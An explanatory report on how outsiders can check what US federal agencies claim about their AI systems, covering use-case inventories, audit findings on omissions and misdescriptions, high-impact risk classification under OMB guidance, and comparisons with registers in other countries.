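# Checking what government agencies say their AI systems do

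## What agencies and their critics disagree about

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose which organizations to audit, to translate for border officers, to match faces against photo databases and to sort benefit claims. They also state publicly which systems they run, what staff do with the output, how often the output is right, and what protects people when it is wrong. Journalists, advocacy groups and people affected by the systems dispute many of these statements, and the agency usually holds most of the evidence that would settle the disputes.

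### Systems, builders and evidence

A deployed system is one that an agency uses in its work, not one that is planned, being piloted or retired. The official US wording is a little wider. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for agencies, covers any use "being actively authorized or utilized" for an agency's mission, so an approved tool that nobody has opened yet could count. The model, which turns inputs into a score or a match, is only one part of such a system, along with the data feed, the cut-off above which something happens, the screen a caseworker looks at, and the instructions about what to do next.

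Agencies often did not build the AI systems they use or plan to use. Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, including planned ones. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the entries that had to name a developer, contractors built 37.3 percent, agencies built 34.1 percent themselves, and the two worked together on 26.1 percent.

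Between them, the agency and its contractor have the code, the training data, the test results, the contract and the logs of the software's outputs and what staff did next, while a person whose claim is in the system has only a letter. But the agency may lack some of the evidence too. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB's director told agencies that if they don't have access to the code, model or data, they should test the system by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back (Vought, 2025).

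An agency can be wrong about its AI systems without lying. During the pandemic, several states hired a company called ID.me to screen unemployment claims for fraud. ID.me denied using one-to-many face search, in which software compares one photo with a whole database, but later admitted that it did. Biometric Update reported that Oregon's employment department had believed the denial. Agencies may also not know which systems their own staff use. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that only one of 14 agencies using face recognition in criminal investigations knew which non-federal systems its employees were using.

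### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud-detection software from a contractor. The software scores each new claim from 0 to 100 and flags those scoring 80 or above. The agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 2,800 claims, of which 800 are fraudulent and 2,000 are honest. The example is invented, so the true figures are known.

The agency tells the public that it calculates the score for every new claim, that the score is only a lead and a caseworker makes every decision, that the score is 98 percent accurate, and that an outside firm tested it before launch. These are different kinds of statements, and different evidence would disprove each one.

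An existence claim is a claim that an agency does or does not use a particular system. On these claims the agency is right, and an invoice or a screenshot would confirm that it uses a system. A single login record would refute a denial, but only a search of every office would confirm one. In 2021 BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* identified five organizations that had told GAO about some kind of face recognition but not about Clearview AI, a company that searches photos gathered from the internet. The outlet's own reporting pointed to Clearview use at those organizations.

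A claim about whether an agency uses an AI system also needs a time period and a definition of "use". GAO's survey lists the US Capitol Police as not having used Clearview between April 2018 and March 2020, but they did use it after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Both statements are true because they cover different periods. GAO also counted a search as "use" when an agency asked a state police force to run it on the agency's behalf. An agency thinking only of software it owns could easily leave out such searches.

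A role claim describes the part a system's output plays in a decision. Suppose an agency says that caseworkers, not its software, make the decisions, but its logs show that payment stops the moment a score reaches 80 and that a caseworker opens the file nine days later on average. The caseworker still decides whether to deny the claim for payment, but the hold was automatic, and a claimant who could not pay rent that week will think it was a decision too. The timestamps therefore show that the agency's role claim is false.

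Agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look. If caseworkers confirm 95 percent of flags, the flags may be good, or the caseworkers may be approving them without checking. A better test would give caseworkers the same files with and without the score and compare their decisions. Even then, reviewers cannot undo the score's influence on which files were selected for review. Das and colleagues make this point about the Social Security Administration's triage tools, which select some disability claims for a quick decision and others for a closer look.

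Agencies' actual claims about an AI system's role tend to be short. In one entry in its inventory (its published list of AI uses), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says that results "cannot be utilized as a determining factor for any enforcement action", but doesn't explain how analysts weigh a match. Outside evidence can give a fuller picture. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed ELITE, a Palantir tool, as a source of addresses and leads, but according to Tech Policy Press, the tool's leaked user guide describes a map of potential deportation targets. The IRS is piloting something close to the invented score. An official there said in November 2026 that an AI agent will assemble suspected fraud cases and a person will decide. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) raises the question of what the agent left out of the file that the person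 reads.

Occasionally an agency claims a larger role for its software than its critics do. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE told lawmakers a match from Mobile Fortify, its face recognition app, is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and its co-signers answered in a letter that they knew of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy allows a face match to be final.

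A performance claim is about how accurate, reliable or even-handed a system is. The score gets 97,800 of 100,000 claims right, so "98 percent accurate" is true after rounding. But five out of seven people it flags are honest, and a program that flagged nobody would be 99 percent accurate, since 99,000 claims are honest. To refute a performance claim, an outsider needs outcomes established independently of the score, for unflagged claims as well as flagged ones. An agency that investigates only what the software flags will never find the 200 frauds the software missed. A breakdown by group also matters, because the 2,000 honest people wrongly flagged could nearly all be recent immigrants and the overall accuracy would be the same.

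A border official testified that Mobile Fortify returned two different, incorrect names for the same woman, according to 404 Media. Those errors are enough to show that the app is not "definitive", if that means never mistaken, but not to establish its error rate. The rates that agencies report can also lack the details needed to check them. FedScoop found an entry in the federal health department's inventory citing an internal study in which "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports". Checking that figure would require knowing who chose the prompts and who judged the reports.

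A safeguard claim is a claim that testing, human review, monitoring or appeal is in place. If the outside firm's report on the fraud score is dated four months after launch, that document alone shows that the claim of testing before launch is false. Other safeguards are harder to check, because a safeguard can exist on paper without happening, or happen without working. For example, an appeal process exists only on paper if no letter mentions it.

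OMB asks agencies nine questions about safeguards for deployed high-impact systems (those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety). Agencies answer about themselves, and eight of the nine questions are multiple choice or tick-all-that-apply. Poor records make it hard to tell whether a check was done. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general found the IRS inconsistent in tracking its data-quality checks on high-impact models. Some checks may have been done but not recorded. Outsiders are worse off when the records exist but the agency withholds them. *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (PEER, 2026) describes an appeal against the Environmental Protection Agency for withholding such records.

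### Disputes that more evidence would not settle

Some disagreements that look factual are about what counts as AI. Whether the fraud score qualifies depends on how its point values were set. Vought excludes software whose behavior comes only from human-defined rules, but adds that no system is too simple to qualify. Under this definition, a score that adds 20 points for a new bank account is not AI if an official chose that number, but is AI if the contractor's software arrived at it by fitting past cases. Claimants would notice no difference between the two.

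Definitions of AI also change. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, agency officials called the definition a moving target. Government-wide guidance required agencies to list every regression model (a basic statistical formula for prediction) in 2023 but not in 2024. A statement like "we use no AI to score claims" could therefore change from false to true without any change to the software. Changing definitions also affect counts of systems. According to Johnson's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), state officials reported no high-risk systems one year and six the next, and some of the six had been missing from the earlier report. In general, an increase like that can come from new software, previously overlooked software, or a new reading of "high-risk", and readers can't tell which from the two counts alone.

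"High-impact" causes more disagreement than "AI" because the label brings obligations. Agencies and critics can dispute whether a nine-day hold on a payment is a "significant" effect, and whether the score is a "principal basis" for it. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS keeps tools out of the high-risk class by pointing to the human who reviews the output, and that this defense is a fallacy. She has a good case under the text of the rule, since Vought wrote that a high-impact finding is possible with or without human oversight. But he also wrote that AI can contribute to a weighty decision without being its principal basis, which DHS can cite in its defense. "Independent" can also mislead, because the independent reviewer that federal rules require for an impact assessment is someone inside the agency who did not help develop the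 system, which is probably not what most readers picture.

An agency and its critics can roughly test whether they disagree only about a word by each describing what happens to a claimant without using it. If the descriptions match, more records will not settle the dispute.

Agencies and their critics can agree on the facts and the meaning of the words and still disagree about values. For example, they may agree that a system that catches 800 fraudulent claims also holds up 2,000 honest ones, but disagree about whether that is acceptable. A higher cut-off would probably spare some honest people and miss some frauds. A good log can supply the numbers for each cut-off, but choosing one is a value judgment. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives a real example of a value dispute. The federal health department had Palantir scan grant applications and flag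 those out of line with the administration's policies. The article observes that opponents abhor this use mostly because of the policy. Better accuracy would not satisfy these critics, and might well make the system worse in their eyes.

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a program in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, that uses AI to evaluate requests for approval of certain medical services. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) describes a dispute over the program's safeguards. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asks whether those clinicians have the time and authority to overrule the software.

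EFF sued for records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first thousand or so pages as showing widespread delays and denials of care and reports of patient harm. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published over 800 more pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Delays and denials are evidence of how well the program performs, but they do not refute what CMS says about clinicians, because a licensed clinician can issue a bad denial. Relevant evidence on that claim would include the minutes spent on each file and the share of recommendations overruled.

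EFF and CMS also disagree about how to describe the program. EFF calls it "outsourcing decision-making" to AI companies, while CMS calls it technology-assisted review. If a clinician signs off on the software's proposal in one minute, the two could agree on how long the review took and still disagree about who made the decision. EFF also wants Congress to limit automated decisions in Medicare. That position involves a judgment about how much delay in needed care is acceptable to avoid waste, a question that would remain open even if CMS were right about every disputed fact.

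### Who does the checking

- GAO can question officials and read internal files, and it reports to Congress.
- Inspectors general audit and investigate from inside an agency, and report to its head and to Congress.
- Courts can order an agency to release records or set aside a decision it has not reasonably explained, once somebody sues.
- Journalists obtain what agencies did not mean to publish, such as leaked user guides and testimony.
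- Researchers compare published records across years and agencies, and test systems when they can get access.
- Affected people know things that may be in no log, such as that the claim was honest.

### Disclosure, explanation and verification

Critics ask for disclosure, explanation or verification, and agencies sometimes supply one when asked for another. Disclosure means the agency makes information about a system available. Explanation means someone gives an account that lets a person understand how the system works or why it produced a particular result. Verification means someone checks a claim against evidence, and it is independent when the agency does not control the checker and cannot alter the evidence unnoticed.

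An agency can disclose a lot about an AI system without explaining its decisions. Suppose it publishes the fraud score's entire code, with several thousand numerical weights. A claimant whose payment stopped could read all of it without learning why, and nobody would have confirmed that the published version is the one in use. Das and colleagues, citing earlier work, also warn that making a system's properties visible does not make it understandable. Many actual disclosures contain far less. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text".

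An agency can also explain a decision clearly without disclosing how it used software or giving the true reason. Suppose the claimant gets a letter saying that the agency is holding her payment because she changed her bank account twice in a month. She understands the letter, but the agency has published nothing about a score, and a caseworker may have picked that reason from a menu after the software flagged her for something else.

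Or GAO's auditors could rerun all 100,000 claims and confirm the 97.8 percent, but leave the details out of the public version because the agency considers them sensitive. GAO left out details of some of the face recognition systems in its 2021 survey for the same reason. The accuracy figure would be sound, but the public still wouldn't know what the score is based on, and the claimant wouldn't know why her money stopped.

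## AI use-case inventories and how accurate they have been

An outsider checking what a US agency says about its AI can start with the agency's AI use-case inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies in the latest government-wide list, which has more than twice the 1,757 entries of the year before. But agencies write their own inventories, so the entries also need to be checked. Auditors have found that some systems are missing, some entries don't belong, and many descriptions are incomplete or wrong.

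### The duty to publish, and when it ends

In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, the first rule requiring agencies to publish inventories. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The government keeps rewriting the detailed instructions. The Chief Information Officers Council issued a set in 2021, and OMB issued another after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Vought's memorandum followed that April, and new reporting instructions came after it. Agencies were to publish under the new rules starting January 28, 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

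The statutory requirement for inventories expires. Under the U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, OMB's director must require inventories within 60 days of December 23, 2022, "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". That period ends in December 2027 if counted from the date of the Act, or in February 2028 if counted from the 60-day deadline. GAO's May 2026 audit, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, interprets the Act as requiring reports through 2027 and notes that OMB's guidance has no end date.

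Unless Congress renews the law, the duty will soon rest only on Executive Order 13960 and OMB's guidance. These are weaker than a law because a president can revoke an executive order at any time, as happened to Biden's order on AI, and OMB can rewrite its guidance without a vote in Congress.

### What an entry contains and who writes it

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) has twelve basic fields for every use. They include the system's name, the office responsible, its purpose and expected benefits, its outputs, its stage of development, and whether the agency wants to withhold the entry from the public. For systems further along in development, the form adds 22 questions about such things as key dates, contract numbers, personal information, training data, and whether the model uses demographic variables. Some of these questions are about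 the agency's IT department rather than the AI system, such as how long the team waited for developer tools. A last group, on testing, monitoring and appeals, applies only to systems that affect people's rights or safety, a category OMB has since replaced with "high-impact".

Suppose the invented fraud score from the previous section belonged to a federal agency. Its inventory entry would show that the score exists, which office uses it, when it started and which contract paid for it. None of the basic or technical fields covers the cut-off of 80, the share of flagged people who are honest, or what happens to a payment while the file waits for a caseworker. The agency could mention the automatic hold in a free-text answer but would not have to. An inventory is therefore most useful for checking existence claims, less useful for role and safeguard claims, which it covers only in outline, and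 of little use for performance claims.

At the IRS, the leaders of the business unit that uses an AI system are responsible for its inventory entry. According to GAO's March 2026 audit, they must file the entry as soon as managers approve resources for the project and update it at least once a year. A central AI governance team has a checklist for reviewing entries, and the Treasury publishes them as part of its own inventory. DHS has a similar process. GAO reports that since October 2024, an inventory manager in each part of the department has had to consult people who know a system before adding it, and a department-wide lead then reviews the submissions.

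OMB collects the forms, but its 2024 instructions leave agencies to vouch for their own answers and don't provide for anyone outside the agency to compare an entry with the system before publication. GAO makes such comparisons afterwards, but only for the agencies it audits.

### What agencies may leave out

The 2024 instructions treat several kinds of AI differently from the rest:

| Kind of use | What the agency must report |
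|---|---|
| Research and development | Nothing, unless the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has approved its move into operations |
| Parts of national security systems, and AI within the intelligence agencies | Nothing |
| AI in the Department of Defense | Totals, without individual entries |
| Uses elsewhere that the law allows an agency to keep from the public | Totals for the public, and details to OMB where possible |

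Agencies may also omit some common commercial products. To withhold an entry, an agency needs a justification, such as an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request agency records. OMB does not let an agency withhold an entry because the public never sees the system, to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. If only one detail is sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

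Agencies can leave a large share of their AI uses unpublished. In December 2023 GAO counted 1,241 uses in the inventories that 20 agencies had sent to OMB, and the agencies had made 888 of them public. The other 353 included uses that GAO counted as undisclosed only because the agency had not answered the question about release. The Department of Energy listed 117 uses and published none, while DHS published all 21 of its uses. In late 2024 the IRS had 107 uses on its internal list and 49 on its public one. DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had kept off its public list without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

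Agencies have little reason to invent inventory entries, so an entry is good evidence that an agency has or plans a system, but the lack of an entry is poor evidence that it doesn't.

### Omission

An inventory can be wrong in three ways. It can leave out a use the rules cover (omission), list something they don't cover (false inclusion), or describe a covered use wrongly or incompletely (misdescription).

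The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, was one of three agencies that reported having no AI in GAO's December 2023 review. But it had adopted a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs, and GAO later concluded that SBA should have reported it. Officials said they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. By 2024 SBA had an internal list of 21 uses, and it said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it did not. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. SBA finally published an inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order.

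GAO's 2023 review did not catch SBA's mistake because it relied on what agencies had submitted. Its auditors compared each inventory with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for obvious errors such as duplicates, and sent officials written questions. Auditors can easily find blank fields this way, but not a system that nobody mentioned.

For its 2026 audit of the IRS, GAO also searched other documents for AI and interviewed the officials responsible for the systems it found. Two kinds of systems were missing even from the internal list, so the right to withhold entries from the public doesn't explain their absence. The first was the AI, including biometric technology, that ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known ID.me was using AI. The second was a set of tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases.

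There may be more AI systems in the IRS's existing contracts, which the agency had not reviewed for AI as of May 2025. A procurement official said that thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Officials pointed out that a keyword search would miss some systems, because contracts tend to specify the result the agency wants rather than the technology. The IRS owns contract software with AI-enabled full-text search, which it lists in its AI inventory, but the procurement office had no plans for a review.

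Other omissions at the IRS were temporary. The agency had begun 43 projects before August 2022, when it first published an inventory, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. One tool, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, went unlisted from November 2022 to June 2025. Over roughly the same period, the IRS went from 10 reported uses to 126, so a good part of that growth came from older, previously unlisted projects. The same could be true of growth in the government-wide total, and FedScoop notes that some changes from year to year reflect only better reporting.

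### False inclusion

The State Department told GAO that it had removed 15 entries from its inventory because they were not AI. Far more often, agencies listed real AI that they should have left out. Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects, more than a fifth of all the entries GAO reviewed. Four agencies listed duplicate entries, including eight with matching names and summaries.

A smaller GAO audit, published in February 2024, looked at DHS's use of AI for cybersecurity. DHS's inventory listed two cybersecurity entries, and officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identifies it as a tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback. Two entries are too few to estimate the error rate in the rest of the inventory. GAO's more important finding was that DHS reviewed entries before publishing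 them but, as DHS acknowledged, did not confirm whether they were AI. In response, DHS adopted the longer chain of review with its inventory managers.

Omissions do more harm than false inclusions because people affected by an unlisted system may never learn about it. OMB evidently agreed, since its 2024 instructions told agencies to lean toward including a use when they were unsure. False inclusions waste a few minutes of a reader's time, but they also inflate the totals, which agencies and reporters tend to quote.

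### Misdescription

GAO reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Thirteen agencies had left out required information, such as the responsible office, a contact or the stage of development. Nine had entered a stage that wasn't one of the official choices, such as "FDA approved" from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

An entry's stage shows whether the system is deployed. Of the 1,241 entries, 346 gave no stage and 151 gave one that was not among the choices, so 40 percent had no standard answer on whether the system was in use. Agencies marked 228 entries as in production.

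GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. All of those recommendations were still open in the status updates GAO posted through the summer of 2024. DHS and Veterans Affairs had sent newer inventories, but GAO found gaps in those too. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy.

The audit of the IRS found similar problems two years later. Of the 126 entries, 62 had at least one quality issue, and more than a quarter did not state the expected benefit. A less visible problem was that one entry covered three uses of the same model. The IRS had first used it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now used it to choose taxpayers for audits based on their risk of noncompliance. GAO argued that each use should have its own entry, because each has its own risks and might or might not count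 as high-impact. IRS officials disagreed because all three uses had a similar goal.

SBA's first inventory gave 2025 operational dates for seven uses, but SBA officials told GAO that all seven were in early development and had no end users yet. Anyone relying on those dates would have thought SBA was running seven AI systems when, by its own account, it had paused all use of AI.

### Complete fields and true fields

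GAO's assessment of DHS has improved since 2024. EconoTimes reports that in February 2026 GAO found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information. Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration.

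Both can be right, because GAO assessed whether the required information was present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford examined whether the public could use it to judge the risks and effects of particular systems.

ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify, its face recognition app, shows that an agency can answer an inventory question without giving enough information to check the answer. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE wrote, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no monitoring results and no error rate. ICE also states in it that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. A reader can't tell from the entry what the protocols measure or who decided they were sufficient.

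A complete entry can also be false. In the invented fraud score example, the outside test report is dated four months after launch. If the agency ticks "yes" for testing before deployment, the entry will still pass a check for completeness. The five agencies whose inventories GAO found comprehensive in 2023 had passed this limited kind of check. One of them, the Justice Department, had four entries. GAO's method could show that the four were filled in, but not that Justice had only four uses of AI.

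Checking that agencies have filled in every field is still worthwhile, because an auditor, court or journalist can later test whether a "yes" is true, but a blank field gives them no claim to test.

### The agencies' explanations

The form contributed to some of the errors. In 2021, agencies could list a system's stage only as "planned" or as one of three lengths of time in production, so they had no accurate option for a half-built system. Veterans Affairs told GAO that it had written its own answers because the choices didn't fit and there was no "other". State Department officials said they had listed research projects because they expected them to move into use. Officials in the IRS's criminal investigation unit found the 2024 instructions unclear about commercial tools. They considered the 2025 version clearer and planned to add seven more uses.

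Changes in the definition of AI, such as the one affecting regression models, forced agencies to revisit entries that had been right when they wrote them. Agencies and auditors can also reasonably disagree about what counts as one use. The IRS listed a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code as a single entry because programmers use both in the same work. GAO wanted two entries because the tools run independently. The IRS's reading has some basis, since its own definition allows several models within one use, but differences like this mean that totals from two agencies may count different things.

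Accurate entries also take staff time. The IRS's governance team has to meet the people who run a system to review its entry properly, and the team suspended these reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. That May, governance officials said they were accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. They told GAO they preferred a partial entry to none. Accepting partial entries is a sensible way for the agency to learn what systems it has, but the public would learn almost nothing from them.

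Security is the hardest of these reasons for an outsider to assess. The criminal investigators said they might have left tools out because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. GAO agreed that the concern was real but did not accept it as a reason to omit the tools entirely. It suggested including a general description in the main inventory and keeping a separate, more detailed list for sensitive uses. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and published a new policy in February 2026 with more detail on contracted and sensitive AI.

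These explanations can account for most of the errors without assuming deliberate concealment, but they don't excuse all of them. Unclear instructions can't explain why SBA compiled a list, announced a publication date and then published nothing.

### Registers in other countries

Other governments usually call their inventories registers. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries in which 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three reported a mandatory list of uses. Ten more had lists that agencies could choose to contribute to.

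Das and Guha collected 8,368 records from national registers and international databases. They report 17 sources, although their 120 pairwise comparisons correspond to 16. They sorted the sources' questions into 23 types of information and measured how many types each source's questions covered and how often the records included them.

The US inventory has fields for 21 of the 23 types, more than any other, and is the only one with a field for how people can appeal. It also has the lowest average completion rate, at 54.9 percent. Argentina's register is 100 percent complete but has fields for only five types, so ranking by completion alone would favor governments that ask for less. Some of the US blanks may also be legitimate, because OMB asks fewer questions about early projects and 44.6 percent of the US entries were still in development.

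European registers differ greatly in size. The Dutch one had 1,507 records and the British one had 133. The British records were almost entirely complete. To see whether registers list the same systems as other sources, Das and Guha compared several of them with Public Sector Tech Watch, a database covering European countries. They could match only six of the database's 135 British records to the UK's own register. They matched nine of 168 records for the Netherlands and 48 of 65 for Norway.

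The low British and Dutch figures could result from many omissions or from differences between the lists being compared. The same system can appear under different names, and the lists may define AI differently or cover different public bodies. Das and Guha matched records by title, organization, web address, date and description, then checked the candidate matches by hand. They warn that they probably missed some true matches and that neither list should be treated as the correct one. An unmatched record is best used as a reason to ask the public body it names whether the system is in use and why the register has no entry for it.

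## Risk classifications and answers that change between releases

How much an agency must report about a system in its inventory depends largely on whether it classifies the system as high-impact. If the agency removes that label from a deployed system, it no longer has to answer OMB's nine questions about safeguards. People who read only the newest inventory will not know that an earlier one included the label or the answers.

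### The high-impact test

In its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, OMB applies the label to AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, credit, housing and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

"Output" means what the AI produces, such as the invented fraud score. The output need only be "a" principal basis, so a decision can have several. A minor input would not count, but OMB sets no threshold between the two. "Actions" can include steps taken before anyone makes a decision, such as an automatic hold on a payment. Because "or" joins the four kinds of effect, a hold that a caseworker lifts after nine days could be significant without being binding. On a fair reading, the fraud score is high-impact no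 matter who makes the final decision, because the score is the only basis for the hold.

Most disputes are about "principal basis". The fullest official reading is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal" and tells agencies to ask what in fact justifies the decision. A software summary of a job application is generally not a principal basis if an official checks the application and can defend the result from it. The summary is a principal basis if officials in practice approve whatever the software proposes. Kupor was writing only about hiring, and he notes that these are OPM's views, not OMB's determinations. To apply his test, an outsider would need case files showing what officials looked at before they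 decided.

OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes are high-impact. They include law enforcement risk assessments of individuals, location tracking of people, immigration risk assessments and fraud detection in government services. To rebut the presumption, an official must document why a use doesn't meet the definition and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The officer has to give OMB the determination only if OMB asks. The use then goes into a middle category, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Agencies must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

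For a use that remains high-impact, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor it for harm once it is in use;
- train the staff who act on its output;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

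Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and OMB told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

| How the agency classifies the use | Must the inventory give a reason? | Must the agency answer the safeguard questions? |
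|---|---|---|
| High-impact and deployed | No | Yes |
| High-impact but a pilot | No | No |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | Yes | No |
| Not high-impact | No | No |

The classification depends on the agency's own account of the role a tool plays. If the agency says a tool only supplies leads, and classifies it accordingly, it doesn't have to tell the public whether it tested the tool or trained the people using it. Yet those answers would help an outsider judge whether staff are able to treat the output as only a lead.

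### Linking three years of entries

Das and colleagues tracked individual AI uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories, which had 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. The 2024 file had no identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 identifiers had different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had none. In its instructions for 2025, OMB let agencies delete the identifier column from their public files.

The researchers therefore started with titles that matched exactly or began with the same long phrase. For the remaining entries, a program scored the similarity of possible pairs within each agency, weighting the title at 72 percent, the description at 20 percent and the bureau at 8 percent. It proposed the best one-to-one matches, and the first author reviewed the stronger candidates. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" passed with a score of 0.51 out of 1, while "Climate Change Assessment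 Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 and did not pass. The process linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, and 150 across all three years.

Because the method gives the title so much weight, it would probably miss a use that an agency had both renamed and redescribed, so the results may understate how much agencies rewrote. Das and colleagues did not assume that unlinked entries were new or discontinued.

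The comparison covered only questions that agencies had to answer in both years. Otherwise, if a use had lost its high-impact label, the agency would seem to have withheld an impact assessment it no longer had to report. Agencies had to say in both years how they had obtained the system for 548 linked uses, but they had to answer in both years about an impact assessment for only 26. Nine of those 26 answers disappeared, but the sample is too small to say much about safeguards in general.

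The form had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. For 2025, OMB added questions about operator training and fail-safes. It dropped questions about telling people that AI is in use, about differences in performance between demographic groups, and about whether the AI could take significant action without direct human involvement. The question about human involvement was the closest the form came to checking a role claim directly.

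### Lost labels and changed answers

Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 228 became high-impact in 2025. The other 44, about one in six, left the top category. Sixteen moved to the middle category and 28 moved to "not high-impact", a classification that agencies don't have to explain. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28. Of the 1,045 linked uses that agencies had not classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, only 13 became high-impact.

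The change of administration probably explains little of this. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find that the Biden and Trump rules cover largely the same AI, although the newer list of presumed uses omits some election and education systems. Both sets of rules use the term "principal basis". Some of the 44 changes may still have been correct, because an agency may have been too cautious in 2024 or changed how it used the system, but readers can't tell which ones were correct without a reason from the agency.

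Many of the reasons agencies had to give were generic. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among the 109 justifications in the middle category. Most of the repetition came from the Justice Department, which used one sentence restating OMB's definition for all 32 of its entries. The other 77 justifications had about 68 different texts. Distinct texts could also be unhelpful. Several Energy Department entries said that the use was in development and its impact "has not been determined", which is a reason to postpone the classification.

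Agencies also classified similar uses differently. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Of the deployed uses that were still high-impact, 102 (44.9 percent) had no answer to the question about potential impacts. Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of them, so the figure is weak evidence about other agencies. Some blanks were temporary, because the inventories were due before the April deadline for safeguards. Das and colleagues note that Veterans Affairs later completed its answers for most uses. It moved the others to categories that didn't require answers.

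Two agencies also account for most of the answers that appeared or disappeared on four questions that agencies had to answer for many uses in both years. These questions covered how the agency obtained the system, its data, its use of personal information and its security approval. Justice supplied 89 percent of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. In 2024 Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical conditions and medications, and named race or ethnicity among the model's inputs. In 2025 it left those questions blank. It gave no sign that the system had changed, so the older entry is the better guide to how the score works.

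### ELITE

DHS may account for nearly half of the AI uses in the middle category. It put 49 of its 238 uses there in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, and Das and colleagues counted 110 in that category across the government in April. One of the 49 is ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people to deport.

DHS gives its reasons in the tool's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. The tool uses large language models to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS argues that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers check them, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation. It lists the tool as deployed since June 2025 and does not have to answer any of the safeguard questions about it.

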